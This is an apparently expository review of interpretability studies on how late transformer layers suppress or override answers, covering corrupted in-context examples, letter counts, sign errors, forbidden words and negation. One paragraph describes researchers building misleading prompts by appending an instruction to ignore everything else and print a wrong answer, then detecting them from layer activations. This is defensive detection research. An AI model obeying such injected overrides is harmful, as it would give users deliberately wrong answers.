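If later layers spread the effect of false examples, a system could take its answer from an intermediate layer instead, which is known as *early exit*. In GPT-J, stopping at layer 16 raised scores by 10 points with permuted labels but lowered them by 1.5 points with correct ones. Halawi and colleagues say that removing the late layers of GPT2-XL helped overall even with correct examples, but their averages show a slight loss. Scores would probably fall much more on tasks like the altered sums, where late heads perform the step that produces the right answer.

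A fixed exit layer also applies to every prompt, good or bad. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, let the exit vary with the input:

1. At each layer in the second half of the network, compare the highest probability given to any allowed answer with a threshold $\lambda$.
2. Answer from the first layer that reaches the threshold.
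3. If no layer reaches it, discard the examples or documents in the prompt and give the model's answer without them, its *zero-shot* answer.

They excluded the first half of the layers because those layers were often confident in wrong answers.

To choose $\lambda$, they compare the loss with and without the supplied context:

$$\ell_c=\ell(\text{early-exit answer with context})-\ell(\text{zero-shot answer}).$$

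If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $\ell_c$ is 1 when the context makes a right answer wrong and −1 when it corrects a wrong one. Learn-then-Test, a statistical procedure, uses a calibration set to find a threshold that keeps the expected value of $\ell_c$ at or below a chosen $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The guarantee holds for new prompts drawn from the same distribution as the calibration set.

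The guarantee covers the average over helpful and harmful prompts. Suppose half of the prompts are helpful and change 20% of answers from wrong to right, while the other half are harmful and change 20% from right to wrong. The average of $\ell_c$ is zero, so the guarantee holds for any positive $\epsilon$, even though the harmful prompts lower accuracy by 20 points. Earlier methods counted negative losses as zero, which would make the average 0.1 here and exceed a limit of 0.05. Wynn and colleagues keep the negative values and rescale the losses and the limit to fit the procedure. They acknowledge that neither method guarantees anything for harmful prompts alone.

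The experiments covered four Llama models on eight classification tasks and T5-Large on questions about a supplied passage. The classification prompts used arbitrary labels such as "river" and "stone" and explained what each one meant. False examples therefore contradicted an explicit instruction, so following them was more clearly an error. Accuracy on these tasks still peaked before the last layer when the examples were false.

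The average loss stayed within the chosen limit in all the experiments. At $\epsilon=0.05$, the method ran 53% fewer layers on the classification tasks than the more cautious version that counts negative losses as zero, and up to 81.8% fewer on the passage questions. These percentages do not measure savings over running the whole model.

On the passage questions, the system fell back on its zero-shot answer for 3.0% of misleading passages and 0.9% of helpful ones. When it did so for a misleading passage, the zero-shot answer was better 71% of the time. But at a threshold of 0.5, the zero-shot answer would have beaten the early-exit answer on about 20% of misleading passages, so the system seems to fall back in only a small share of the cases where it would help.

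The accuracy lost when the examples are correct depends on the threshold. On many tasks, Wynn and colleagues found thresholds that lost no more than 5% of the accuracy gained from correct examples and still gave higher accuracy than the full model when the examples were false. On others, protecting against false examples lost more of the benefit of correct ones. A smaller $\epsilon$ also makes this larger loss more likely. The system cannot avoid the trade-off by treating the two kinds of prompt differently, because whether the examples are correct is not known in advance.

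Belrose and colleagues tried to detect misleading prompts to Pythia 12B from their trajectories, meaning the tuned-lens probability of each answer at every layer. They made the misleading prompts by adding an instruction to ignore everything else and print a wrong answer. Outlier detectors trained only on normal trajectories separated misleading prompts from normal ones almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. A simpler detector, which measured how unusual the middle layer's vector was, did as well or better on eight of the nine, so detecting these attacks rarely required the whole trajectory.

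## Letter counts and signs that are lost in the last layers

Late layers can also produce wrong answers when nothing in the prompt is misleading. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can say how often a letter occurs in a word. The researchers concluded that the models often compute the right count internally, and that a few components in the last layers then suppress it. Their measurements show that the wrong count overtakes the right one in the late layers, but do not establish that any component suppressed the right count.

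### What the models answer and what probes can read

Datta and colleagues tested six base models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, along with their instruction-tuned versions. They used 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", in which the right answers 1, 2 and 3 were equally common, and took the top-ranked token as the model's answer.

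The base models scored close to chance (33%). Qwen and Gemma answered "1" for almost every word, while the Llama models split their answers about evenly among the three counts. Most of the instruction-tuned models alternated between "1" and "2" and scored around 40%. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct mostly kept answering "1" and did slightly better than the others. Datta and colleagues attribute this to 1 being the most common count in natural words. But a model that always answers "1" scores exactly a third on a balanced test, so something else must explain the advantage.

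They then trained a linear probe for each letter and layer to predict the count from the residual stream. At the last token of the word, accuracy was above 80% at most layers in every model. In Qwen2.5-3B, they also probed the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer, and accuracy there stayed below 80%.

These percentages are not directly comparable with the models' 33%. The probes' data include words that lack the letter, and a count forms a class only if at least 1,000 words have it. For a rare letter such as "q", a probe may only have to detect whether the letter is present, and guessing would score 50%. The training and test sets have no words in common, but at the word level they can share pieces of words, so a probe could learn that words ending in "ness" contain at least two s's.

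A probe learns its own weights, so it can show that information is present but not that the model uses it. Datta and colleagues note that the lower accuracy at the end of the prompt suggests some of the information never reaches the position where the model would use it. That part of the failure would occur before the last layers.

### How much the gap grows in the last layers

To find where the right count loses out, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens before and after the attention and MLP parts of each layer. They tracked the gap

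$$\Delta_p = P(\text{answer given}) - P(\text{correct count}).$$

They interpret growth in this gap as suppression of the correct count. Averaged over about 100 prompts, with wide variation between them, it grew by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP in the next-to-last layer | about 4 | negligible |
| Attention in the last layer | about 9 | about 0.2 |
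| MLP in the last layer | about 8 | about 7.5 |

They report similar profiles in the larger and instruction-tuned models.

The gap also grows when a component raises the wrong answer without changing the right one. It can grow even when the last layer raises the logits of both answers equally. Suppose that before this layer "1" has a probability of 2% and the correct count, "2", has 1%, with the rest spread over other words. If the layer raises these probabilities to 50% and 25%, the gap grows from 1 percentage point to 25, although the correct count is now 25 times as probable and the logit difference is still $\ln 2\approx 0.69$.

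Datta and colleagues write that the last layer suppresses the correct count, and also that it amplifies the model's default answer, raising that answer's probability by about 30% in Qwen and 7% in Llama. But Qwen's last layer widens the gap between the two answers' probabilities by only about 17 points. If the default answer's probability rose by 30 points and the gap grew by 17, the correct count's probability must also have risen, by 13 points. The figures may come from slightly different calculations, but they do not establish that the correct count's probability fell.

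### Selection on wrong outputs

The lens analysis covers only prompts that the model answered wrongly. On these prompts the wrong count has to be ahead at the output, so the gap has to end above zero. If the gap is close to zero in earlier layers, as it is when all the digits are still improbable, it has to grow by the output.

A hypothetical example shows how large an effect this selection can have by itself. Suppose the correct count and a wrong count each have a probability of 50% before the last layer, which then shifts their logit difference by 1 in a random direction. The layer favours neither count, so the model answers half of the prompts correctly. The correct count's probability rises to 73% on those prompts and falls to 27% on the rest. Someone who looked only at the wrong answers would conclude that the layer suppresses correct counts.

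A correct count that clearly leads at an intermediate layer and then loses the lead would be better evidence for an overridden answer. A gap can grow without the correct count ever having led. Qwen answers "1" to nearly everything, so a fixed push towards "1" could explain its errors even if no component responds to the correct count. The same push would help on every prompt whose answer is 1. It might even lower the average loss on natural text, if a letter usually occurs once and the model cannot read the count reliably. Falling back on the most common answer would then resemble the effect of the token-frequency neurons that Stolfo and colleagues found.

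### The patching evidence

Datta and colleagues also patched activations from one prompt into another with a different word, letter or both. They measured how much this restored the logit lead of the first prompt's correct count over the mean of the two leading wrong answers. No head consistently restored much of this lead, but one head in Qwen2.5-3B had a negative score of 10–15%, so patching in its output reduced the lead.

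This is more direct evidence of suppression than the growing gap, because the head's output changes with the prompt and works against that prompt's answer. Datta and colleagues describe it as "head 4 of the final layer (L32 H4)" and cite it in support of the 9 points they attribute to attention in the last layer. But Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers (Vicidomini, 2026, *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*). With layers numbered from zero, the last one is L35, and L32 is the fourth from the end. Unless the label is a misprint, the head cannot be part of the last layer's attention.

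The score is also an average that weights each result by its size. If nine results are +0.02 and one is −0.30, the ordinary mean is −0.01 but the weighted mean is −0.18. A score of −10 to −15% could therefore come from a few prompts.

The patching prompts also differ from the lens prompts. For patching, Datta and colleagues kept only pairs in which the first prompt's correct count had a higher logit than the average of the competing counts. They chose the lens prompts because the model got them wrong, so the two methods may describe different cases.

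### Telling suppression from amplification

Three controls would help to separate the explanations:

1. **Centred logits.** Follow each count's logit separately, relative to the mean over the vocabulary.
2. **Correctly answered prompts.** Measure the same components on prompts the model gets right, and on all prompts together.
3. **Ablation on held-out prompts.** Remove the named components on prompts that played no part in choosing them, and compare the result with removing random components from the same layers. Halawi and colleagues did something close to this with false induction heads.

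The possible explanations predict different results:

| What the late component does | Correct count's centred logit on wrong answers | The same on right answers | Effect of removing the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppresses the correct count | Falls | Falls | More right answers |
| Always promotes "1" | Changes little | Rises, if the answer is 1 | Fewer answers of "1", and more right answers only if the other components favour the correct count |
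| Promotes whichever count leads | Changes little | Rises | Smaller leads, but few changed answers |

A balanced test matters for the ablation, because a model could otherwise gain accuracy by switching its default answer to a more common one. Datta and colleagues report no ablation of the components they name.

### The same layers write right and wrong signs

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) compares correct mathematical solutions with ones in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and does the remaining arithmetic correctly. In one solution, Qwen2.5-72B gave the determinant of a matrix as 323 instead of 83 because of a single minus sign. The full set has 3,253 solutions, right and wrong, from five instruction-tuned models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, 4×4 determinants and integration by parts.

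They replayed each solution up to the token before the sign and used the logit lens to measure how far the written sign led the other one. This lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in 72–97% of determinant errors and 70–100% of integration errors, depending on the model. For correct signs, the lead mostly peaked just as late, except in Gemma-3-27B on determinants, where only 36% did. On plain subtraction problems, which the models almost always got right, the lead peaked late every time in the other four models. A late peak is therefore normal when these models write a sign and does not indicate an error.

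Agarwal and colleagues also selected solutions by their output, keeping only those in which the written sign led by at least 2 logits at the end for this analysis. This removed 377 of the 1,080 determinant errors. But they applied the same rule to right and wrong answers, so the comparison between them does not depend on selecting only failures.

The median trajectories for determinant errors show little evidence of a correct sign that is later lost. Halfway through the network, the wrong sign was level or ahead in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Phi-4, and its lead ranged from −0.3 to +4.2 logits. In Mistral-Small, the two signs stayed within 2 logits of each other through three quarters of the depth. So in a typical error, the middle layers either did not clearly favor one sign or already favored the wrong one. The clearest late reversal was in Qwen's *correct* solutions, where the right sign was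 6.3 logits behind at three quarters of the depth and took a lasting lead only at 94%.

To find out which components produce the late lead, Agarwal and colleagues calculated each MLP layer's direct effect on it. A *stamp* is a layer that favours minus whichever sign the model goes on to write, and an *amplifier* favours the sign the model is writing. Both favour minus when the model writes minus, so only solutions with a written plus can tell them apart. For determinants, the average effects in logits were as follows, with positive numbers favouring the plus:

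| Layer | Plus was wrong | Plus was right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, L79 | +2.99 | +3.38 |
| Phi-4, L39 | +1.56 | +2.12 |
| Gemma-3-27B, L58 | −0.98 | +2.30 |
| Mistral-Small, L39 | −0.14 | +0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, L75 | −0.72 | −1.02 |

The layers in Llama and Phi-4 are amplifiers. Qwen's layer is a stamp that pushes towards minus even when plus is correct. When Qwen correctly writes a plus, another layer, L77, outweighs that push. Gemma's layer behaves like a stamp on errors and an amplifier on correct answers, and the effect of Mistral's layer on errors is too small to classify. None of the five layers consistently works against the correct sign, since even Qwen's helps whenever minus is correct.

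In these results, the late push usually follows the written sign or a general preference for minus. The measure compares only two tokens, so it does not show which token's score the push changes.

The preference for minus predates instruction tuning, at least in Qwen, where layer 78 of the base model also favours minus. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the preference comes from ordinary mathematical writing, which puts a sign on negative results ("−67") but not on positive ones. They have not checked this against training data.

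### What removing and reversing the push changed

The direct effects do not show whether the model needs these layers to write the sign. When Agarwal and colleagues removed the sign-related part of one layer's output at a time, the lead barely changed, except at Llama's last amplifiers. Removing it from five layers together had a much larger effect in Llama and Qwen, where the wrong sign's lead on held-out determinant errors fell by 4.25 and 2.52 logits, more than with any of 40 random sets of five layers. It had almost no effect in Mistral and Phi-4.

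They also tried to change the sign itself by altering the output $m$ of the chosen MLP layers along a direction $\hat d$ that points towards minus:

$$m' = m-\alpha\,(m\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d .$$

They call this minus-removal, but the name fits only $\alpha=1$, which sets the component along $\hat d$ to zero. The main results use $\alpha=3$, which makes a layer that had pushed towards minus push twice as hard towards plus. A changed sign at this strength shows that the direction can control the output, but not that the model had needed the original push.

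For determinants at $\alpha=3$, the intervention changed these shares of the written signs:

| Model | Wrong minus changed | Correct minus changed | Correct plus changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 39% | 59% | 10% |
| Mistral-Small | 34% | 63% | 79% |
| Phi-4 | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28% | 42% | 0% |

In four of the five models, the intervention changed a larger share of correct minus signs than of wrong ones. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the direction represents "minus" but does not distinguish wrong minus signs from correct ones. The effect depends on the direction, since a random direction of matched size changed only 1 of 923 wrong minus signs across both tasks. Wrong minus signs were easier to change in integration, where the intervention flipped 13 of 14 held-out errors in Llama.

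A patching experiment also suggests that the errors don't come from late layers failing to pass on a signal that correct solutions contain. Replacing a layer's activation in a wrong solution with its average from correct solutions should have restored such a signal, but it fixed almost no errors. The test is limited because the average includes correct solutions with both signs, which may blur the signal for either one.

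Phi-4 barely responded, although its late peaks were among the clearest. The wrong sign led by a median of 17.8 logits on determinants, and about 15 late MLP layers contributed to that lead. Agarwal and colleagues had predicted the failure before scoring the held-out data. Overall, 23 of their 29 preregistered checks passed.

Their results do not support their broader explanation that stamps yield to this intervention and amplifiers resist it. On both tasks, Llama, which they call a pure amplifier, changed more often than Qwen, the purest stamp. The size of the lead and the number of layers behind it explain Phi-4's resistance better.

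All these rates describe the sign at one position, so they do not measure how many problems the intervention would solve. Agarwal and colleagues could not score complete solutions at scale because strongly steered models often stopped before giving a usable answer.

### MLPs that write against a truth direction

MLP layers can also reduce the difference between true and false statements in the residual stream. Vicidomini studied this in 14 models with at most about 3 billion parameters, using pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." Vicidomini subtracted one residual vector from the other at the final full stop of each pair, and used the main direction of these differences as a *truth direction*. It separated true statements from false ones best between about 35% and 65% of the network's depth.

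At this peak layer, the MLP wrote more strongly along the truth direction for true statements than for false ones in 13 of the 14 models. In the next layer, the sign of this difference reversed. In Qwen2.5-3B, it went from +0.58 to −0.93. Phi-2 was the exception, with a negative value at both layers. The result seemed to show that MLPs begin to counteract the truth signal immediately after the layer where it is most readable.

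Vicidomini suspected that the method had produced the timing of the reversal and repeated the analysis with truth directions fitted at other layers. Wherever a clear direction existed, the reversal generally came one layer after the layer where the direction was fitted, so its timing had no special connection to the peak. The direction had been fitted to a residual stream that already contained the MLP's output, which made the MLP look aligned with it. When the direction was fitted just before the MLP added its output, that output usually opposed the direction in the same layer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B at block 15, the standardized difference changed from +0.57 to −0.41.

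A more general pattern remains, in which attention tends to strengthen an existing truth direction and MLPs tend to oppose it. The larger of two models with expert routing, which sends each token through only some of the MLPs, did not fit this pattern. The pattern resembles the opposition between successive layers that Patrawala and colleagues found.

Part of the MLPs' opposition does make truth harder to read. In 18 tests on layers after the peak in six models, Vicidomini removed only the part of the MLP output along the truth direction. Truth became easier to read in 17 tests, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. AUC, the probability that a true statement scores higher than a false one, rose by only 0.014 on average. At the layer where the reversal occurred, removing the rest of the MLP output instead made truth harder to read in three of the models, so later layers were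 using some of what the MLP wrote.

This reversal differs from the suppression of an answer because it happens near the middle of the network, and the truth direction need not affect any token's logit. After a full stop, the model has to predict how the next sentence begins, and the truth of the previous sentence may matter little for that. The models also completed only 26–42% of a sample of the facts correctly, so many of the pairs may have involved facts the models had not learned.

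## Forbidden words and negated statements

Some prompts require a model to reject the word it would otherwise choose. For example, a prompt might ask for the end of the idiom "By the ____" but forbid the word "book". The probability of "book" may still rise in some layers, in which case a drop in late layers is part of answering correctly.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied such prompts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. Each of the 2,500 prompts called for one word, such as the end of an idiom or the name of a currency, and told the model not to use it. Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt, 40,000 in all.

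To measure how strongly the context invites the forbidden word, Rana calculated the probability $P_0$ that the model gives it without the instruction, and called this *semantic pressure*. The chance $p$ that the model says the word anyway rises with the pressure:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(-2.95+2.76P_0)}}.$$

The formula gives 5% at $P_0=0$, 17% at 0.5 and 45% at 1. The measured rates ran from 5% at low pressure to 44% at high pressure. The instruction prevented the word more than half the time, even when the model would almost certainly have produced it otherwise.

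### Where obedient and disobedient answers part

Under the logit lens, the forbidden word's probability stays near zero until about layer 21 and then rises, whether or not the model goes on to say the word. The probability peaks near layer 25 and then falls when the model obeys, but keeps rising to the output when it disobeys.

As with the letter counts, sorting answers by outcome guarantees part of this difference. It also guarantees part of the gap in another of Rana's comparisons. Among prompts with similar pressure, the instruction lowered the word's probability by 0.63 less in failures than in successes. But this gap would be close to zero if the instruction worked equally well on every prompt. Suppose the word has a probability of 0.9 without the instruction, and the instruction cuts this to 0.1 on half of the prompts and does nothing on the rest. The average drop is then 0.72 in successes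 and 0.08 in failures, a gap of 0.64. Rana's similar figure suggests that the instruction tends to either work well or barely work at all.

Measured by direct effects, the MLPs between layers 22 and 27 push towards the word more strongly in failures than in successes, and attention pushes against it less. This evidence is correlational, and the result for attention changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, attention in layer 27 opposed the word *more* in failures (−0.132, compared with −0.048 in successes). Failures come disproportionately from high-pressure prompts, where both pushes may be larger, so a comparison that ignores pressure can mislead.

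Rana patched activations between runs with and without the instruction. Late-layer activations from the run without the instruction can bring the forbidden word back, and those from the run with it can suppress the word. This is causal evidence that the late layers carry the instruction's effect. But Rana patched the whole residual stream, so the experiment doesn't show whether attention or the MLPs produce the effect.

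Rana's first version attributed 87.5% of failures to *priming*, in which naming a word makes the model more likely to say it. This included any failure in which the model attended more to the forbidden word than to the "do not", or in which the instruction raised the word's probability. For the revised version, Rana also checked successes and found the same attention pattern in 93% of them, compared with 90% of failures. The instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes, so priming does occur, but in most failures the instruction lowers the probability too little.

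### Evidence for earlier suppression

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, place the main decisions earlier. They gave nine open models instructions such as "do not mention X", followed by distracting text of varying length, and found that X often became more likely. Their neutral prompts left out the whole instruction, including the word X, so the comparison does not separate the effect of forbidding a word from the effect of mentioning it.

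When they disabled single attention heads, they found that heads in layers 0–7 tended to suppress the word and heads in layers 8–16 had mixed effects. From layer 20 on, the effects were generally small. This is compatible with Rana's late split, because an early head can act through later layers, and the logit lens shows a change only after those layers.

Probes for forbidden concepts show another early rise and fall. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained linear probes to detect these concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, using only cases where the model avoided the word. At the last token, the gap between the probe's scores on these prompts and on prompts without the concept was largest at layer 3 and shrank in deeper layers. When the prompt mentioned the concept without forbidding it, the score stayed high. Ramnauth and Scassellati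 suggest that later layers weaken the concept once it is no longer needed for the answer. When scores were averaged over all tokens, the concept remained detectable at nearly every layer, but this average includes the tokens that name it.

### Heads that push the forbidden word down

In an older paper, *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) traced the suppression to individual model components. They asked Llama-2-7b-chat to complete facts such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" while forbidding one word. Forbidding the right answer lowered its odds more than a thousandfold on average, compared with forbidding a wrong one.

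They split the final residual vector into 1,057 parts: one for the embedding, 1,024 for the attention heads and 32 for the MLPs. They then took a run in which a wrong answer was forbidden and replaced some of its parts with those from a run in which the right answer was forbidden, without letting the changes affect later components. Replacing 35 parts (28 heads and 7 MLPs) was enough to reproduce the full suppression.

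The ten most important heads placed an average of 19.6% of their attention on the forbidden word, compared with 0.9% for the other heads, and tended to lower the score of whatever they attended to. Suppressing heads also attended to the word more when it was the answer the model would otherwise have predicted, much as L10H7 does in GPT-2 small. But the components varied widely. One of the 28 heads placed only 0.04% of its attention on the forbidden word, and the researchers could not fully explain the attention of any single head.

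Some of these heads also suppress words that aren't forbidden. With the irrelevant word "floor" forbidden, the model answered "California" with a probability of 96.3%. When the prompt also described the model as an assistant "from California", that probability fell to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the top answer. Replacing the top suppressing head's output with its output from the original run made "California" the top answer again, at 37.3%. These heads respond partly to a word's presence in the prompt, so they follow the instruction imprecisely.

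The same tendency is useful when a model must list items without repeating any. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. At each step, MLPs from the middle layers onward raised the logits of all three answers, including any already given. From about layer 28 of 32, both attention and MLPs lowered the logits of the answers already given.

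Blocking attention from the last position to the earlier answers made the late MLPs suppress those answers less, so part of the MLPs' suppression depends on what attention brings in. The experiments covered only lists the models got entirely right, so they do not show whether weaker suppression explains repeated answers.

### Constructing "not a gas"

A model can also avoid a word by raising the scores of suitable alternatives. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared two hypotheses about how a model completes a prompt such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Under the *suppression* hypothesis, the model raises the scores of animals in general and then lowers those of amphibians. Under the *construction* hypothesis, it forms a representation of "not an amphibian" that raises the scores of suitable answers, such as mammals.

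Six base models were tested on 648 pairs of prompts, one containing "not" or a similar word and the other affirmative. Each pair had two candidate answers, such as "dog" and "frog". The models scored the right answer higher on 92–97% of the affirmative prompts but only 45–58% of the negated ones. Negation still affected the models' outputs, shifting the logit difference towards the right answer in at least 95% of pairs.

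Late attention seems to cause many of the errors. Zhou and colleagues restricted attention at the last position to the first token and the last token itself, so it could not bring in information from the rest of the prompt. Applying this restriction from layer 17 of 32 onward raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Mistral-7B, accuracy rose from 45.2% to 65.9%. They chose the best starting layer using the same prompts, so the reported gains are probably somewhat inflated. They conclude that the late heads follow a shortcut, promoting "frog" because it is associated with "amphibian", regardless of the "not". However, late layers also correct wrong preferences in some sentence pairs that differ only in polarity.

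To find out how the models process negation correctly, Zhou and colleagues followed it through the network. With a prompt about things that are not gases at room temperature, the account runs as follows:

1. **Combining the words.** Early attention copies information about "not" to the position of "gas". By layer 4, a simple classifier can tell negated from affirmative prompts almost perfectly at that position.
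2. **Moving the result.** Around layer 14, attention carries a representation of "not a gas" to the last position. Under the logit lens, this attention output promotes "solid".
3. **Producing answers.** MLPs between about layers 17 and 25 turn this into specific words. One feature in layer 22 promotes "metal", "silver" and "metallic".

The causal evidence concerns the second step. Restricting attention in a small window of layers around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts. The same layers proved important in a separate patching test, in which attention outputs at the last position were replaced with those from the affirmative prompt. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) also found a head near the middle of the network, L5H11, whose removal made GPT-2 small less sensitive to negation on one dataset but more sensitive on another.

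These interventions show that the attention output matters, but not whether it raises "solid" or lowers "gas". To find out, Zhou and colleagues decoded the attention outputs of layers 10 to 18 and had another language model label the ten most promoted and the most suppressed tokens. At least one layer promoted a token related to the negated meaning in more than 80% of examples, and at least one suppressed a token related to the original concept in more than 30%. Both counts peaked at layer 14. The researchers conclude that models use both mechanisms but rely more on constructing the negated meaning.

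Chance matches are more likely to raise the percentage for promoted tokens, because more words fit "not a gas" than are closely related to "gas". Labelling the affirmative prompts in the same way would show how often such matches occur without negation. Both percentages also leave out the size of the effect on the logits, and strongly suppressing one word could matter more than weakly promoting several others.

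For the third step, Zhou and colleagues used *contrastive attribution*. Let $y_-$ be the right answer to the negated prompt and $y_+$ the right answer to the affirmative one. For a component whose output is $x_-$ on the negated prompt and $x_+$ on the affirmative one, the score is

$$\big(\mathrm{Norm}(x_-)-\mathrm{Norm}(x_+)\big)\cdot d, \qquad d=W_U[y_-]-W_U[y_+].$$

Suppose the two answers are "silver" and "oxygen". If an MLP adds 1.1 to silver's lead over oxygen on the negated prompt and 0.2 on the affirmative one, its score is the difference, 0.9. The score identifies MLPs that respond to negation, but like any logit difference, it cannot distinguish construction from suppression.

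That distinction rests on the features inside these MLPs. The researchers extracted them with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break an activation down into a few active features. The tokens that the features promoted usually made sense, while the tokens they suppressed usually did not. But the researchers inspected only about 20 examples by hand, and found features promoting suitable answers in eight of them.

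### Two routes to the same answer

Suppression and construction can both put "dog" ahead of "frog", but they affect the remaining words differently. In this invented example, one late layer subtracts 3 from frog's logit and another adds 3 to dog's:

| | Frog | Dog | All other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| After lowering "frog" by 3 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| After raising "dog" by 3 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.03 |

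Lowering "frog" spreads the probability it loses over every other word, in proportion to what each already had. This works if the next-best word is suitable. In the California example it was not, and a wrong answer became the top prediction. Raising "dog" gives the model a definite replacement, but leaves "frog" more likely than lowering it directly does.

The tasks may favour different routes. "Not a gas" describes a group of acceptable answers that a model can construct, while "Do not say 'book'" rules out one word and gives little indication of what to use instead, so suppression is the more obvious solution.

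Comparing the two main studies can't test this idea, because they used different models and measures. Rana used an instruction-tuned Qwen model. Zhou and colleagues traced the mechanism in base versions of Llama and Mistral, and used a 28-layer Qwen2.5 base model only to test accuracy and late attention. Rana mainly measured the probability of one forbidden word, while Zhou and colleagues mostly measured the difference between two answers. Neither measure separates suppression from promotion. A direct comparison would need both kinds of prompt in one model, with separate centred logits for the rejected word and its replacement. The letter-counting results of Datta and colleagues lack the same control.

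## Wrong preferences in middle layers that late layers correct

Late layers can also correct a wrong preference in the middle layers. The fullest study of this is *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, July 2026), a single-author preprint. Deng gave language models pairs of prompts with opposite answers and found that the middle layers often leaned towards the wrong answer. Deng calls this lean the *wrong-dip* and argues that late layers correct it.

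### Comparing two prompts at every layer

Deng wrote 278 *minimal pairs*, each consisting of two prompts that differ only in a word or phrase that reverses the answer. In 200 pairs the change reverses a value, in 48 it adds an explicit negation, and in 30 it concerns permission. Both prompts in a pair have the same two candidate answers, $t_{\text{pos}}$ and $t_{\text{neg}}$. At each layer $\ell$, Deng used the logit lens to measure how far the first candidate led the second in each prompt, and subtracted one lead from the other:

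$$m_x(\ell)=\mathrm{logit}_\ell(t_{\text{pos}})-\mathrm{logit}_\ell(t_{\text{neg}}),\qquad \mathrm{DiD}(\ell)=m_a(\ell)-m_b(\ell).$$

DiD stands for *difference in differences*. If one candidate is simply a more common word, this raises its lead equally in both prompts and cancels out. Deng treats the sign of the DiD at the last layer, $s$, as the model's decision, and defines two measures relative to it. The first is the deepest wrong excursion between 25% and 90% of the network's depth:

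$$\text{dip}=\max_{0.25\,\le\,\ell/L\,\le\,0.9}\big(-s\cdot\mathrm{DiD}(\ell)\big).$$

The second is the *commit depth*, the last relative depth at which the DiD has the opposite sign to the output.

For example, "fine" and "banned" are candidate completions for two invented prompts, "The rules permit dogs. Bringing a dog is" and "The rules do not permit dogs. Bringing a dog is".

| Depth | 25% | 50% | 70% | 85% | 100% |
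|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of "fine" after "permit" | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Lead of "fine" after "do not permit" | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 | −2.0 |
| DiD | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0.6 | 5.0 |

The final DiD is positive, so the dip is 0.9 and the commit depth is 70%. If the model had not yet processed the "do not", "fine" would have the same lead in both prompts and the DiD would be zero. A negative DiD means that the negation has temporarily increased the lead of "fine", which is odder than the negation having no effect.

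The DiD does not show which answer leads in either prompt. If the final leads were 3 and 1, the DiD would be +2 and the pair would count as correct, although the model would answer "fine" both times. In the negation experiments of Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, adding "not" usually shifted the scores in the right direction, but often not enough to put the right answer ahead. Deng's reported accuracy of at least 97% in all models therefore may not mean that the models answered nearly every prompt correctly.

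Taking a maximum over many layers also inflates the dip. If the DiD fluctuated randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 over 18 independent layers, the largest dip in the wrong direction would average about 0.36. Doubling all of a model's logits would double its dip without its preference reversing any more often.

The commit depths are lower than "late rescue" suggests. They averaged 55–59% of the network's depth in the largest models Deng tested, which have 32 billion parameters, and 34% in the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. In a typical pair, then, the preference has the right sign well before the last quarter of the network, and only a minority of pairs are corrected late in the strict sense.

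### Lens controls and transplanted states

The logit lens can give misleading results in middle layers, so Deng repeated the measurement with two tuned lenses. The dip shrank with a lens trained on prompts of the same kind as the test pairs, but returned with one trained on general text. Deng concludes that the first lens had learned to undo the dip. This is plausible because a tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so it can hide changes that happen in late layers.

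The lens trained on general text is the usual kind, while Deng's first lens is closer to a probe trained for one task. But a lens trained on general text may decode these unusual prompts badly, so the dip that reappears with it could partly be a decoding error. Deng gives no figures for either lens.

A stronger control avoids lenses. Deng used *Patchscopes*, a form of activation patching that moves a vector from a source prompt $S$ into a different target prompt $T$ and lets the model continue from there:

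$$h^{(\ell^*)}_{i^*}(T)\;\leftarrow\;h^{(\ell)}_{i}(S).$$

When Deng transplanted middle-layer vectors into a neutral prompt, the vectors pushed the model towards the wrong answer. The remaining layers still ran, but could no longer attend to the original words. This suggests that part of the correction depends on information that late layers would otherwise have retrieved from the original prompt through attention. Deng calls the dip measured this way the *causal dip*, but does not specify the neutral prompt or the layers used.

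The two measures can differ greatly. For Llama-3-8B, the raw logit lens gave a dip of 0.72, while transplantation gave a causal dip of 0.023. Llama's raw-lens dip is at least about as large as Qwen2.5-7B's, but its causal dip is less than a tenth as large. Deng therefore uses only the causal dip to compare model families.

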